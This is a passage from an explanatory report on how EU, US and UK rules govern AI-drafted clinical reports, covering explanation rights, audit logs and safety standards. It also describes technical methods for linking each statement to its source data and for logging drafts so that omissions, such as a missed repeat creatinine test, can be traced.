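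But the right exists only for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page confirms. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices instead become high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I. So a patient whose X-ray report came from a generative system generally has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The Act's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them also applies only to Annex III systems.

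Annex III overlaps slightly with medical devices because it includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care, some of which are medical devices. If such a system helped a hospital decide that a patient could wait, the patient could invoke Article 86. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare services, and systems that set prices for health insurance. None of these systems writes clinical reports, although all of them may use one as input.

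The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, offers another route to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, Article 86 matters only where the GDPR does not already provide a right to one. The GDPR's right covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are made solely by automated means, so a report signed by a clinician normally falls outside it. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue the same about AI drafts that a clinician always signs unread, although a court might well distinguish a clinical note from a credit score.

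The GDPR's plain right of access is likely to be more useful for most patients. It entitles them to a copy of their personal data, which can include the recording and transcript of a consultation if the hospital or its supplier still has them. The patient in the kidney example could then search the transcript for the request the letter left out.

### What applies now and what waits until 2028

Almost none of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Lewis Silkin, 2026). It delayed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices and other regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, and the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the rules were delayed because the necessary technical standards,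 guidance and certification capacity were not in place.

The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the European Parliament's summary of the text it adopted in June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically be high-risk, provided that their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A manufacturer that builds a report-drafting function into an ultrasound machine might argue that the function only assists users. That argument looks weak if the function could omit a suspicious lesion from the report, because the omission could delay a cancer diagnosis. The change would also make little difference to software that is itself a medical device, because the Act treats such software as a product rather than a component.

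Two lighter duties already apply, regardless of device status. Under one, hospitals and manufacturers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though Lewis Silkin notes that the amended law no longer requires a particular level of knowledge. In practice, a hospital would document its training.

Providers of systems that generate synthetic text must also mark the output in a machine-readable format. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The Act exempts systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Plain transcription probably falls within that exemption. A scribe that turns a twenty-minute conversation into half a page is harder to classify, because its purpose is to select and reword. Even where the duty applies, the mark lets software detect that a machine composed the text but does not show whether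 the text is correct. A mark attached to a file may also be lost when a clinician pastes the text into a patient's record.

### The device-law revision that could remove the duties

The AI Act's 2028 date may never apply to medical devices in its current form. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the two EU regulations on medical devices and laboratory tests, procedure 2025/0404(COD). An evaluation had found that the existing regulations caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). One clause of the proposal would move both regulations from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, so most of the Act would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission would instead write AI requirements into device law through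 secondary legislation.

While that proposal was pending, EU lawmakers declined to make the same change through the Omnibus. Parliament had wanted it, and industry associations including MedTech Europe had lobbied for it, but Taylor Wessing reports that the compromise of 7 May 2026 left devices under both laws. It allowed the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Lawmakers did make the change for machinery, which gives device manufacturers a precedent to cite.

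Industry argues that the AI Act duplicates existing requirements. A manufacturer in class IIa already maintains a risk-management file, technical documentation and a post-sale monitoring system, which a notified body assesses. The AI Act requires its own version of each. In October 2026, sector organisations called for a single regulatory route to avoid this overlap and speed up access to innovation, according to Redacción Médica's *La industria europea pide una vía regulatoria única para la IA sanitaria* (2026). The German chambers of commerce (DIHK, 2026) likewise say that the AI Act adds complexity and overlapping regulation for software.

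TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, takes the opposite view. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned in September against a "sector exit", the removal of medical devices from the AI Act alongside the device reform. It believes that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members certify medical devices, so they have a commercial interest in mandatory assessment, just as manufacturers have one in avoiding it.

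The Bundesärztekammer supports the reform's general aims but has a more specific objection. The AI Act puts duties on deployers, a concept the device regulation lacks. A hospital's duties to organise human oversight, check input data, monitor the system and report incidents would therefore disappear unless lawmakers wrote them into device law. In its draft, the Commission says only that it would "take into account" the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when drawing up the new rules. The Bundesärztekammer wants the Commission to adopt those requirements, because merely taking them into account could weaken them. It also wants the exemption to wait until the replacement rules are in force.

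The Commission's wording refers to Section 2, which contains Articles 12, 13 and 14 on logging, information and oversight. The duties to keep the logs, in Articles 19 and 26, are in Section 3. Under that wording, device law might therefore require a product to be able to produce logs without requiring the manufacturer or the hospital to store them for any set time.

Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's changes largely retain the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband was still warning about exemptions from the AI Act on the day of the vote, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B or something close to it. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree on a text before the revision becomes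 law. Until they do, a manufacturer has to plan for 2 August 2028.

### What the FDA wants a clinician to see

The United States has no counterpart to Article 12. Its most detailed expectations about explanation come from the FDA's fourth criterion for decision-support software. Developers must meet them only if they want their software to stay outside device law.

National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) sets out what the agency recommends so that a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation:

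- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for;
- the medical information the software needs as input, with instructions in plain language;
- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the underlying algorithm;
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything known or unknown that the clinician should consider.

The first three items can go in the labelling, and a clinician might read them once. The last has to appear with each recommendation. Software that proposes "acute kidney injury, stage 1" would need to show the two creatinine values with their dates, the 1.83-fold rise and the KDIGO threshold. It should probably also show that it had no figures for urine output, which KDIGO uses as a second measure of severity. A clinician could check all of this without knowing anything about the model.

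With this criterion, the FDA is concerned with the clinician's judgement at the moment of the decision. The criterion does not require anyone to store what the clinician saw, so a product might display an excellent justification one day and be unable to reproduce it the next. An investigator reviewing the decision later depends on other rules.

### American rules on logs, certified software and research records

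The most widely applicable requirement is one sentence in the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law. It requires organisations to put in place mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. It applies to hospitals, practices and their business associates, the companies that handle patient data on their behalf. A scribe vendor is normally a business associate, so the requirement applies to it directly, whether or not its product is a device.

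This rule is a security measure that lets a hospital discover, for example, that an employee opened a celebrity's file. A separate provision requires regular review of the logs. The rule does not list the events to record or mention prompts, model versions or drafts. HIPAA also sets a six-year retention period for the documentation it requires, but does not clearly extend that period to raw activity logs. A hospital could satisfy HIPAA with a log showing who opened and signed a note, yet be unable to tell which words the software wrote.

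A different federal rule covers AI in electronic record software. In 2024 the health department's office for health information technology, now called ASTP/ONC, added a disclosure requirement to its certification programme for such software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software who supply a predictive decision-support tool have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", such as the tool's purpose, uses the developer cautions against, the data behind it, tests of its validity and fairness, and the schedule for updates. This information, often called a model card, describes the tool as a whole and does not explain particular outputs.

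The requirement covers only decision-support tools that the record developer supplies, so it does not cover a stand-alone scribe that a hospital buys from another company. In December 2025, ASTP/ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model-card requirements from certification. The 2024 text remains the law until a final rule removing it takes effect. A hospital that wants the information would do better to demand it in the purchase contract than to rely on certification.

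Vendors also advertise compliance with 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's regulation on electronic records and signatures. Part 11 has the most explicit audit-trail language of any American rule in this field. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trails of each action that creates, changes or deletes a record, and changes may not obscure earlier entries. A signature must show the signer's name, the time and the signature's meaning, such as review or approval.

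Part 11 covers only records that a company or researcher submits to the FDA or must keep under FDA regulations, such as drug trial data and a device manufacturer's quality records. Hospitals write ordinary discharge summaries to meet clinical needs, state law and insurers' payment conditions, so Part 11 does not apply to them. The FDA has said that it does not intend to assess a hospital's record system against Part 11, even when a trial draws on the hospital's records. The regulation matters once the data enter the trial sponsor's system. A vendor's claim of compliance may still be evidence that its product can keep a proper audit trail, but it does not mean that the law requires one for the notes the product drafts.

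### State laws on disclosure

State legislatures have concentrated on disclosure to patients and clinician review of the text. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on the patient's medical record. Practitioners must act within the scope of their licence, review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards, and tell patients that they use AI. These duties fall on the practitioner, not the manufacturer.

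The Texas conditions apply to use "for diagnostic purposes". A scribe that only summarises the conversation may not trigger them, but one that also lists possible causes almost certainly does. Device law similarly distinguishes documentation from decision support, so a software update that adds such a list could change both the doctor's duties and the product's legal status.

Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, health facilities and practices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about clinical matters must include a disclaimer and say how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, as when a doctor checks a discharge letter before sending it. Letting review replace disclosure is reasonable only if the doctor actually checks the letter.

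Illinois has stricter rules for psychotherapy. Under a law from August 2025, a therapist who records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help prepare the notes must first tell the client in writing, state the purpose and obtain consent.

These three laws give patients notice that AI was involved, but none entitles them to learn why a sentence appears in the record. None sets a minimum retention period for drafts.

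### England's safety standards for products that are not devices

In England, two clinical safety standards apply to digital products for the National Health Service (NHS) whatever their status under medical device law, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. DCB0129 requires the supplier to verify that its product is safe. DCB0160 applies to the NHS organisation that uses the product, which must also make sure that the supplier has met its obligations.

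Both standards centre on a hazard log and a safety case. The hazard log lists the ways the product could harm a patient, with the causes, the likely severity and the measures that reduce the risk. It is not a record of what the software did on a given day. An entry for a discharge-summary tool might describe a draft that omits a follow-up test a consultant requested aloud, so the family doctor does not order it and the patient's condition worsens. The safety case sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician with training in safety, oversees the work under each standard.

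These documents address omissions better than most of the rules above. Before the product goes live, someone must record in them that a missing sentence can harm a patient and explain how the omission will be caught. A reviewer can then challenge an explanation such as "the clinician will notice". But an investigator cannot use a safety case to find out what happened in a particular consultation. DCB0160 requires a plan for monitoring the product, and the organisation decides what data to collect for it.

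The third version of NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes, dated 29 July 2026, builds on these standards. It adds security certification and data protection duties, including an assessment of the risks to patients' privacy. Trials are not exempt, and according to Bird & Bird, an organisation may run a pilot only if it is time-limited and isn't used to avoid compliance. Suppliers should also be ready to show how the product performs with regional accents, with people who speak English as a second language, and with patients who have speech disorders. This matters for documentation as well as fairness, because when a product mishears a patient, the record will match a transcript that is itself wrong.

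The supplier registry collects some of this evidence in one place. A supplier has to complete the NHS's assessment of digital products, register its product with the MHRA as a medical device where applicable, provide evidence of real-world benefit in the intended setting and describe how it monitors performance. Suppliers self-certify, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that the submission is complete. It does not endorse the products, and each hospital remains responsible for what it buys. The hospital's safety officer therefore still has to read the documents that a listed supplier has filed.

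Patients in the UK have rights similar to those under the EU's privacy law, including the right to get a copy of their data and to know what an organisation collects, why, and how long it keeps it. The UK has no equivalent of Article 86.

### Where the law does ask about the model

On its page about the *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the legislation partly by noting that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act requires people to document, test, supervise and record, but seldom to find out why a system made a decision.

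The nearest exception is the technical documentation for high-risk systems. Annex IV of the Act requires the manufacturer to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the training data. The manufacturer must keep this file for ten years. It is meant for authorities and notified bodies, and clinicians would not normally see it. Authorities can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and tests and documents have proved insufficient. A language model's source code would reveal little about its behaviour, which comes from billions of numerical values set during training.

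The Court of Justice set the most demanding standard in a February 2025 case about credit scoring. It held that the GDPR entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must describe what the system did, not just sound plausible, and the person must be able to understand it, so a formula or an algorithm would not be enough. This comes close to legally requiring a faithful explanation, which a rule-based system could provide far more easily than a generative one. However, the right applies only to automated decisions, so it will usually not cover a medical report that a clinician has genuinely reviewed.

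None of these texts requires each sentence of a report to link to its source data. The FDA's fourth criterion comes closest, but it covers recommendations, not the ordinary statements that make up most of a clinical note. An AI scribe could comply with every rule described here and still leave the signing doctor to search the medication record by hand to check "ibuprofen stopped". A hospital that wants such links has to ask for them when it buys the product.

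## Linking each statement in a report to its source

Source links vary widely in quality. One link may open a record hundreds of pages long while another opens a single laboratory value, and either may fail to support the sentence beside it. A hospital that asks a supplier for links therefore needs to know how the software makes them and how to judge their quality.

### From a draft to a set of links

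Software links a finished draft to its sources by splitting the text into single claims, searching the source data for passages or values that might support each claim, and testing whether they do. It then shows the clinician the links, and flags or withholds unsupported claims.

A whole sentence is often too large a unit to check, because part of it may be true and part false. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, and compares whole sentences with "atomic claims", simple statements that each assert one thing. In summaries written by doctors, almost 20 percent of the sentences were uncheckable, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. Only 0.4 percent of the atomic claims were uncheckable.

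But a language model does the splitting, and it can introduce errors. According to one summary, several tests, including a heart ultrasound, showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection, which makes no medical sense.

The software then looks for evidence. In text, it can search for passages that share words with the claim or have a similar meaning. Chung and colleagues retrieved up to 50 facts from the patient's record for each claim, and found that the number of facts retrieved affected the results more than any other setting they varied. Agreement with clinicians was still rising at 50, so some claims probably looked unsupported only because the search had missed the evidence. For laboratory results, a database query is more reliable because it can fetch every creatinine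 value for one patient in date order. *DOSSIER* describes a way to check claims against a patient's record without sharing any of that record with a language model.

The next step is to test whether the evidence supports the claim, meaning that someone who read only the evidence would have to accept it. In VeriFact, a language model compares the claim with the retrieved facts and returns one of three verdicts. "Supported" means that the record fully backs the claim, "Not Supported" means that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means that the record doesn't mention it. One AI-written summary stated that a patient was intubated (given a breathing tube) because of worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes showed that the tube was for a procedure. The model returned "Not Supported", although a search for "intubated" would have found many matches.

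A good link takes the clinician straight to the evidence. The evidence for "ibuprofen stopped" is the medication entry with the drug and the time, and the evidence for the kidney diagnosis is the two dated results and the threshold. The clinician should also be able to open the surrounding text, because a short quotation can leave out an "if" or a "not".

If a claim has no support, the software can mark it, remove it or try to correct it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system for answering medical questions that checks each atomic fact against newly retrieved text and rewrites the ones that fail, up to three times. Automatic correction is riskier in a patient's report, where the fault may lie in the written record. Suppose the kidney draft had included "repeat creatinine within a week", which the consultant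 had only said aloud. A checker that searched only the written record would find no support, and a product that removed unsupported claims would delete the sentence the family doctor needed most. If the product flagged the sentence instead, a clinician who had been in the room could keep it.

### Recording the source while building the text

The most dependable way to trace a statement is to record its source when the software writes it. For example, a rule-based program can attach the two creatinine values it fetched to the sentence it produces. Alu and Oluwadare (2026) note in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* that early rule-based decision systems were auditable for this reason.

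A language model can work in a similar way if it writes a placeholder, such as "latest creatinine", and ordinary software fills in the number from the record. The model then cannot invent the value, though it can still pick the wrong field or write a false sentence around the right number. For narrative text, the software can choose the source passages first and give the model a small set for each sentence. The link then shows which passages the model received for that sentence, but the model may still have added something they don't contain.

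### Retrieving passages and quoting them

Another method gives the model the relevant passages and tells it to quote one after each claim. Ordinary software can then catch invented quotations by comparing each one with the source, without a second model. This check does not show whether a genuine quotation supports the claim, and results on that question are much less encouraging.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 222 synthetic questions about four American guidelines for heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same passages for each question. Eleven of the 14 attached a genuine quotation to more than 90 percent of their claims, but the quotations often did not fully support the claims. Even the best model, GPT-5 mini, fully supported only 78 percent of its claims with quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations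 to 98.0 percent of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1 percent of its claims.

In most failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. Zhang and colleagues then had a language model search the same passages for better evidence, which raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported to 85.1 percent. Most of its claims were therefore supported by what it had read, and the fault was in its choice of quotations. An explicit instruction to support every point of a claim helped most models but did not eliminate the gap.

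The researchers call their test a near-best case because the material contained an answer to each question. Patient records are less orderly than guidelines, with copied text, contradictions and gaps, so a supplier should not assume that its product would do better on them.

### Using the model's attention weights

In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present ClinTrace, a method that links statements to their sources using the model's attention weights. A language model calculates these weights each time it produces the next fragment of a word, and they affect how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the calculation. ClinTrace reads the weights as the model generates text and needs no extra training.

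ClinTrace averages the weights across all parts of the model that compute them. For each fragment of the new text, it adds up the weights within each source sentence and picks the sentence with the largest total. A source sentence becomes a citation if enough fragments point to it. For example, if the threshold is half, a line of a transcript is cited when 14 of the 20 fragments in a new sentence point to it. The largest totals also give a groundedness score. A low score means the model spread its attention thinly, which may be a sign of a hallucination.

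The researchers tested ClinTrace on 1,662 online consultations and 1,603 chest X-ray reports. In the X-ray task, the models wrote the impression from the text of the findings, not from the images. Qwen3-8B is a general-purpose model, while HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B has extra medical training. The F1 score below combines the share of proposed citations that are correct with the share of correct citations that the method finds. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen sentence with full support has a higher groundedness score than one without full support, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

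| Result | Qwen3-8B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Citation F1, X-ray reports | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| Citation F1, consultations | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| Exactly the right set of citations, X-ray reports | 75.6% | 92.2% |
| Exactly the right set of citations, consultations | 60.6% | 58.2% |
| Separating supported from unsupported sentences | 0.59 | 0.77 |

When the researchers simply asked the same models to name their sources, F1 was between 29 and 42, not far above the 27 to 31 from random assignment. This is a strong reason not to trust the citations a small model writes for its own text.

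The method is much weaker at detecting hallucinations. Withholding the 20 percent of the medical model's sentences with the lowest groundedness scores raised the share of sentences with full support from 61.7 to 72.6 percent. Only 63 percent of the model's correctly cited sentences had full support, so a sentence can draw on the cited line without being fully supported by it.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced the reference answers for both tests, and the researchers inspected only 100 of its judgements by hand. They also caution that attention is correlational, so a model can give a passage a high weight without basing the statement on it. In practice, a hospital that uses a model through a supplier's interface usually cannot see the model's attention weights.

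### Checking the finished draft with a second system

A separate checker needs no access to the model that wrote the draft, so a hospital can use it with any product. The best-known example is VeriFact, whose final study appeared online in NEJM AI on 24 December 2025. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), VeriFact agreed with clinicians' judgements 93.2 percent of the time, while the highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5 percent.

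*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the accompanying dataset of 13,070 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians judged each statement against the patient's notes. The majority verdict became the reference, and further clinicians settled cases where all three disagreed.

The headline comparison probably overstates the checker's advantage over clinicians. The 2025 preprint gives separate figures for sentences and atomic claims in AI-written summaries. On sentences, the checker agreed with the reference 92.7 percent of the time, and clinicians agreed with one another 84.7 percent of the time. On atomic claims, the figures were nearly equal, at 88.8 and 88.5 percent. The 88.5 percent in the headline matches the clinicians' result on atomic claims, but the checker's best result was on sentences. The checker also had an easier target, because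 its reference was a majority vote, which removes some of the noise in individual judgements.

Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, so high overall agreement is a poor measure of agreement on the errors a checker is meant to catch. On statements that at least one clinician marked "Not Supported", agreement among the clinicians fell to between 31 and 34 percent. This much disagreement among experts makes it impossible to measure a checker precisely on those statements.

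The checker did worse on summaries written by doctors, partly because the doctors knew things that were not in the available notes. Even with the two negative verdicts merged into one, agreement on these summaries was about 79 percent. Chung and colleagues expect a similar decline if a clinician adds new information to an AI draft. It therefore makes sense to run such a checker before the clinician edits the draft, and to treat later warnings about the clinician's own additions with more caution.

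A hospital can combine these methods by having software attach laboratory values and medication entries as it builds the text, the model quote from the transcript for the narrative, and a separate checker test the result. The hospital should test the whole product, because the software around the model strongly affects how well claims are supported. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 16 AI systems investigate questions about real patients' records. The share of claims with supporting evidence depended more on the program that ran the model than on the model's capability. It averaged 96.5 percent for models in OpenAI's Codex and 87.7 percent for models in Anthropic's Claude Code.

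### Linking a finding to part of an image

A sentence about an X-ray has to link to a place in the image, usually a box or an outline, because there is no source text to quote. Software that locates an abnormality before describing it, such as See-Mode's breast ultrasound tool, has this link from the start. A vision-language model can also output box coordinates with each finding, or a separate model can search the image for a region that matches a finished phrase, such as "opacity in the left lower lobe".

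Developers can also train a checker for these links. They take real reports, change some of the findings or locations, and train a model to tell the genuine pairs from the altered ones. The checker can catch when a report places a real abnormality in the wrong lung. However, the errors developers invent may differ from those a report-writing model makes.

Testers usually score a box by dividing the area it shares with an expert's box by the total area the two cover. Suppose a radiologist draws a square with 40 mm sides, and the software draws one of the same size 10 mm further right and 10 mm lower. The squares share 900 mm² and together cover 2,300 mm², so the score is 39 percent. This counts as a miss under a common threshold of 50 percent, although a radiologist who followed the link would probably look in the right place.

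Some links to images are much less precise. When a consultation included a photograph, ClinTrace treated the whole image as one source, so it could show that a sentence drew on the photograph but not which part.

Negative findings are harder to link to part of an image. "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) has no abnormal region to outline, and a normal report consists largely of such sentences. The software could highlight the places where fluid would collect, but the radiologist would still have to look at them. A sentence such as "the nodule has grown" needs a region outlined in each of two scans. Even an accurately placed box shows only where the software found something, not whether the shadow inside is pneumonia or an old scar.

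### Three measures of a linked report

Link precision is the share of links that support their claim. Coverage is the share of claims with at least one supporting link. Recall is the share of relevant source facts that the report includes. A tester can calculate the first two from the report and its links, but recall requires someone to list the relevant facts first.

Suppose a draft makes ten claims, nine of which have a link, and eight of the links support their claims. Precision is 8/9, or 89 percent, and coverage is 8/10, or 80 percent. The ninth claim is true, but its link leads to the wrong passage. The tenth is a hallucination with no link. Clinicians have listed 12 relevant facts in the source data, and the nine linked claims each state a different one, so recall is 9/12, or 75 percent.

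The table shows what happens if the software then withholds both claims that lack a supporting link. The table also gives the same measures for the kidney draft.

| Draft | Link precision | Coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten claims | 8/9 = 89% | 8/10 = 80% | 9/12 = 75% |
| After withholding two claims | 8/8 = 100% | 8/8 = 100% | 8/12 = 67% |
| Kidney draft | 3/3 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |

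Withholding the statement makes precision and coverage perfect, but it removes a true and relevant fact from the report. A supplier that reports only precision and coverage can improve its figures by making its product write less.

The kidney draft links "acute kidney injury, stage 1" to two creatinine values and "ibuprofen stopped" to a medication entry. Its precision of 100 percent depends on judging the two creatinine values together. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries, instead requires each cited sentence to support the output on its own. Neither 92 nor 168 µmol/L shows a 1.83-fold rise by itself, so under that rule precision would fall to one in three links and coverage to one in two statements. For calculations, counting the inputs and the rule as a single piece of evidence makes more sense.

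The names of these measures also vary. Chatrath and colleagues use "claim-level precision" for the share of all claims that have supporting evidence, which corresponds to coverage here. It ranged from 87 to 97 percent across their 16 systems. The share of required findings that the systems reported, which is close to recall, ranged from 60 to 84 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of supported claims (97.1 percent) but reported 76.8 percent of the required findings. Claude Opus 5 reported the most required findings (84.3 percent), and 88.4 percent of its claims were supported. A buyer who saw only one of these measures might choose a different product depending on which one it was.

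### Real sources that do not settle the claim

Citations now fail more often because a real, relevant source does not support the claim than because the source is invented. In the tests by Chatrath and colleagues, at least 98.5 percent of the record identifiers that each system cited were genuine. *MedCite* (2025) illustrates the more common problem with the statement that apples are rich in vitamin C. One citation lists oranges, strawberries and kiwis as good sources of the vitamin, and another discusses the fibre in apples, but neither states that apples contain much vitamin C.

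The same mistake occurs with patients' notes. In ArchEHR-QA 2026, a research competition with 167 cases, teams had to link each sentence of an answer to numbered sentences in a clinical note. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that language models given no worked examples had trouble distinguishing direct evidence from loosely related context, even though they were told to leave unsupported sentences unlinked. In the kidney case, a link from "ibuprofen stopped" to the note "consider stopping ibuprofen" would look convincing at a glance, but the note records a suggestion, and the patient might have kept taking the drug.

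The source can also be wrong. VeriFact treats everything in the patient's record as true, including misdiagnoses and outdated text that clinicians have copied from note to note. A correction in a later note does not remove the error from the earlier ones, so a search may find the false version first. If an ambient scribe transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the transcript and the note will both give the wrong dose, and a reader can find the error only by listening to the audio. A link to an earlier AI-drafted note is also weak evidence, because that note may contain the same hallucination. Links should lead as far back as possible, to the laboratory result or the recording.

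Some true statements do not come from a single passage. "Stage 1" is an inference from two values and a rule, so it depends on which values are chosen. In a test case about kidney injury after a CT scan, Chatrath and colleagues use the patient's lowest creatinine from 3 to 12 months before admission as the baseline, if there is one. If the invented patient had a value of 80 µmol/L six months earlier, the rise would be 2.1-fold and the injury stage 2. Links to 92 and 168 would show that both results and the arithmetic were correct, but not that there was a better baseline. The clinician therefore needs to see how the software chose the baseline as well as the numbers it used.

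Claims that something did not happen need even more evidence. Chatrath and colleagues require at least two creatinine results from the 48 hours after the scan, none showing a sufficient rise, to conclude that a patient had no kidney injury. With fewer results, the correct answer is that the data are insufficient. In another of their cases, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but the record did not show that anyone had sampled it. Seven of the 16 systems still asserted that the fluid was not infected, a claim that no link could support because nobody had done the test.

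### What links cannot reveal

Both statements in the kidney draft pass the procedure, at least with 92 as the baseline, and a clinician who opened every link would find nothing wrong. The procedure checks only claims that appear in the draft, so it would not catch the missing repeat test even with a better search or a more accurate checker.

To find the omission, someone has to start from the source data and check whether each important fact reached the report. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a method in which clinicians choose the key facts of a case and several language models then vote on whether the summary includes each one. A hospital could do this for a few dozen past cases before it buys a product, but having clinicians list the key facts of every consultation would take much of the time the software is meant to save. A language model could draw up the list instead,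 but it would have to judge which facts are relevant, and that same judgement failed when the draft left out the test. How well such automated checks find omissions would need to be measured.

Software can also use the links in reverse to highlight the parts of a transcript that no sentence in the draft cites. In the kidney case, it would highlight the consultant's request. It would also highlight greetings, repetitions and small talk, because a good note leaves out most of a conversation, and the clinician would have to pick out the one line that mattered. If nobody recorded the ward round, the software could not highlight the request, and the draft could score 100 percent on all three measures without it.

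## Keeping a log from which a report can be reconstructed

If the software keeps a log while producing the letter, an investigator can use it a year after the invented patient's kidneys fail to find out whether speech recognition, the model or the signing doctor dropped the consultant's request for a repeat test. The investigator could not learn this from the links in the signed letter.

### What an investigator needs

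The log should start with a snapshot of the source data at the moment of drafting, because staff keep adding results and correcting old entries. It should record both when each sample was taken and when its result became available. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores the two times separately. In a public sample of hospital records, 71 percent of timed events became available later than they occurred. For one patient's thyroid test, the gap was about eight hours. An investigator who had only the sample time might blame the software for ignoring a result that was not yet available.

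The log also needs the exact text the software sent to the model, including the instructions (the prompt) and any retrieved documents, such as a guideline. The patient's record is not enough, because some products shorten it before sending it. A stored copy of the guideline shows whether the letter followed an outdated version.

The model version, prompt version and settings matter because each can change the draft. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave one model the same maths problems with different limits on the length of its answers. It scored 0.08 percent with a limit of eight tokens (word fragments) and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024. A letter's follow-up plan often comes last, so a draft that reaches its limit may lose the plan. The log should therefore record why the model stopped.

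The last items are the raw draft, the clinician's edits, the signed text, and who signed it and when. Comparing the raw draft with the signed text is the only way to tell the software's words from the doctor's. For the kidney letter, with invented details and a recorded ward round, the log might look like this:

| Entry | Time, 12 March | Event | What the log stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12 | Recording | Audio of the ward round, 6 min 40 s |
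| 2 | 09:20 | Transcript | Speech-recognition version 5.2; full text, including "repeat the creatinine within a week" |
| 3 | 10:42:03 | Snapshot of source data | Creatinine 92 µmol/L (sample 10 March 07:10, available 08:25) and 168 µmol/L (sample 12 March 07:05, available 08:31); ibuprofen stopped 12 March 09:31; transcript |
| 4 | 10:42:04 | Request to the model | Model version 3.1; prompt version 17; temperature 0.2; seed 4711; limit 400 tokens; retrieved document: KDIGO staging table; complete text sent, including the whole transcript |
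| 5 | 10:42:09 | Raw draft | "Acute kidney injury, stage 1; ibuprofen stopped"; model stopped before the limit; source links |
| 6 | 10:44:10 | Review | User 2207, resident doctor, opened the draft; no edits |
| 7 | 10:44:32 | Signature | Signed text, identical to the raw draft; user 2207; "reviewed and approved" |

The consultant's request is in the transcript and in the text sent to the model but not in the raw draft, so the model left it out. The doctor signed 22 seconds after opening the draft and did not add the request. If the hospital had kept only the signed text, the investigator could not have ruled out that the doctor had deleted the request.

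Investigating a pattern across many reports takes more than the log of a single letter. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital group that finds a cluster of delayed follow-ups, many of them after visits that an AI assistant had documented. Its investigators need to know which version was running at each visit, how the prompts changed over time, what approvals were behind each change, and how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits. For the kidney letter, a separate record would need to show who replaced prompt version 16 with 17, who approved the change and what tests they relied on. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many organisations such details are spread across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

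### Replaying the log and running the model again

The investigator replays the log by reading the stored items in order. This needs no model and gives the same answer every time, so it can establish what the software wrote that morning. Running the model again on the stored input produces a new draft. If the new draft contains the request for a repeat test, that does not show that the original did.

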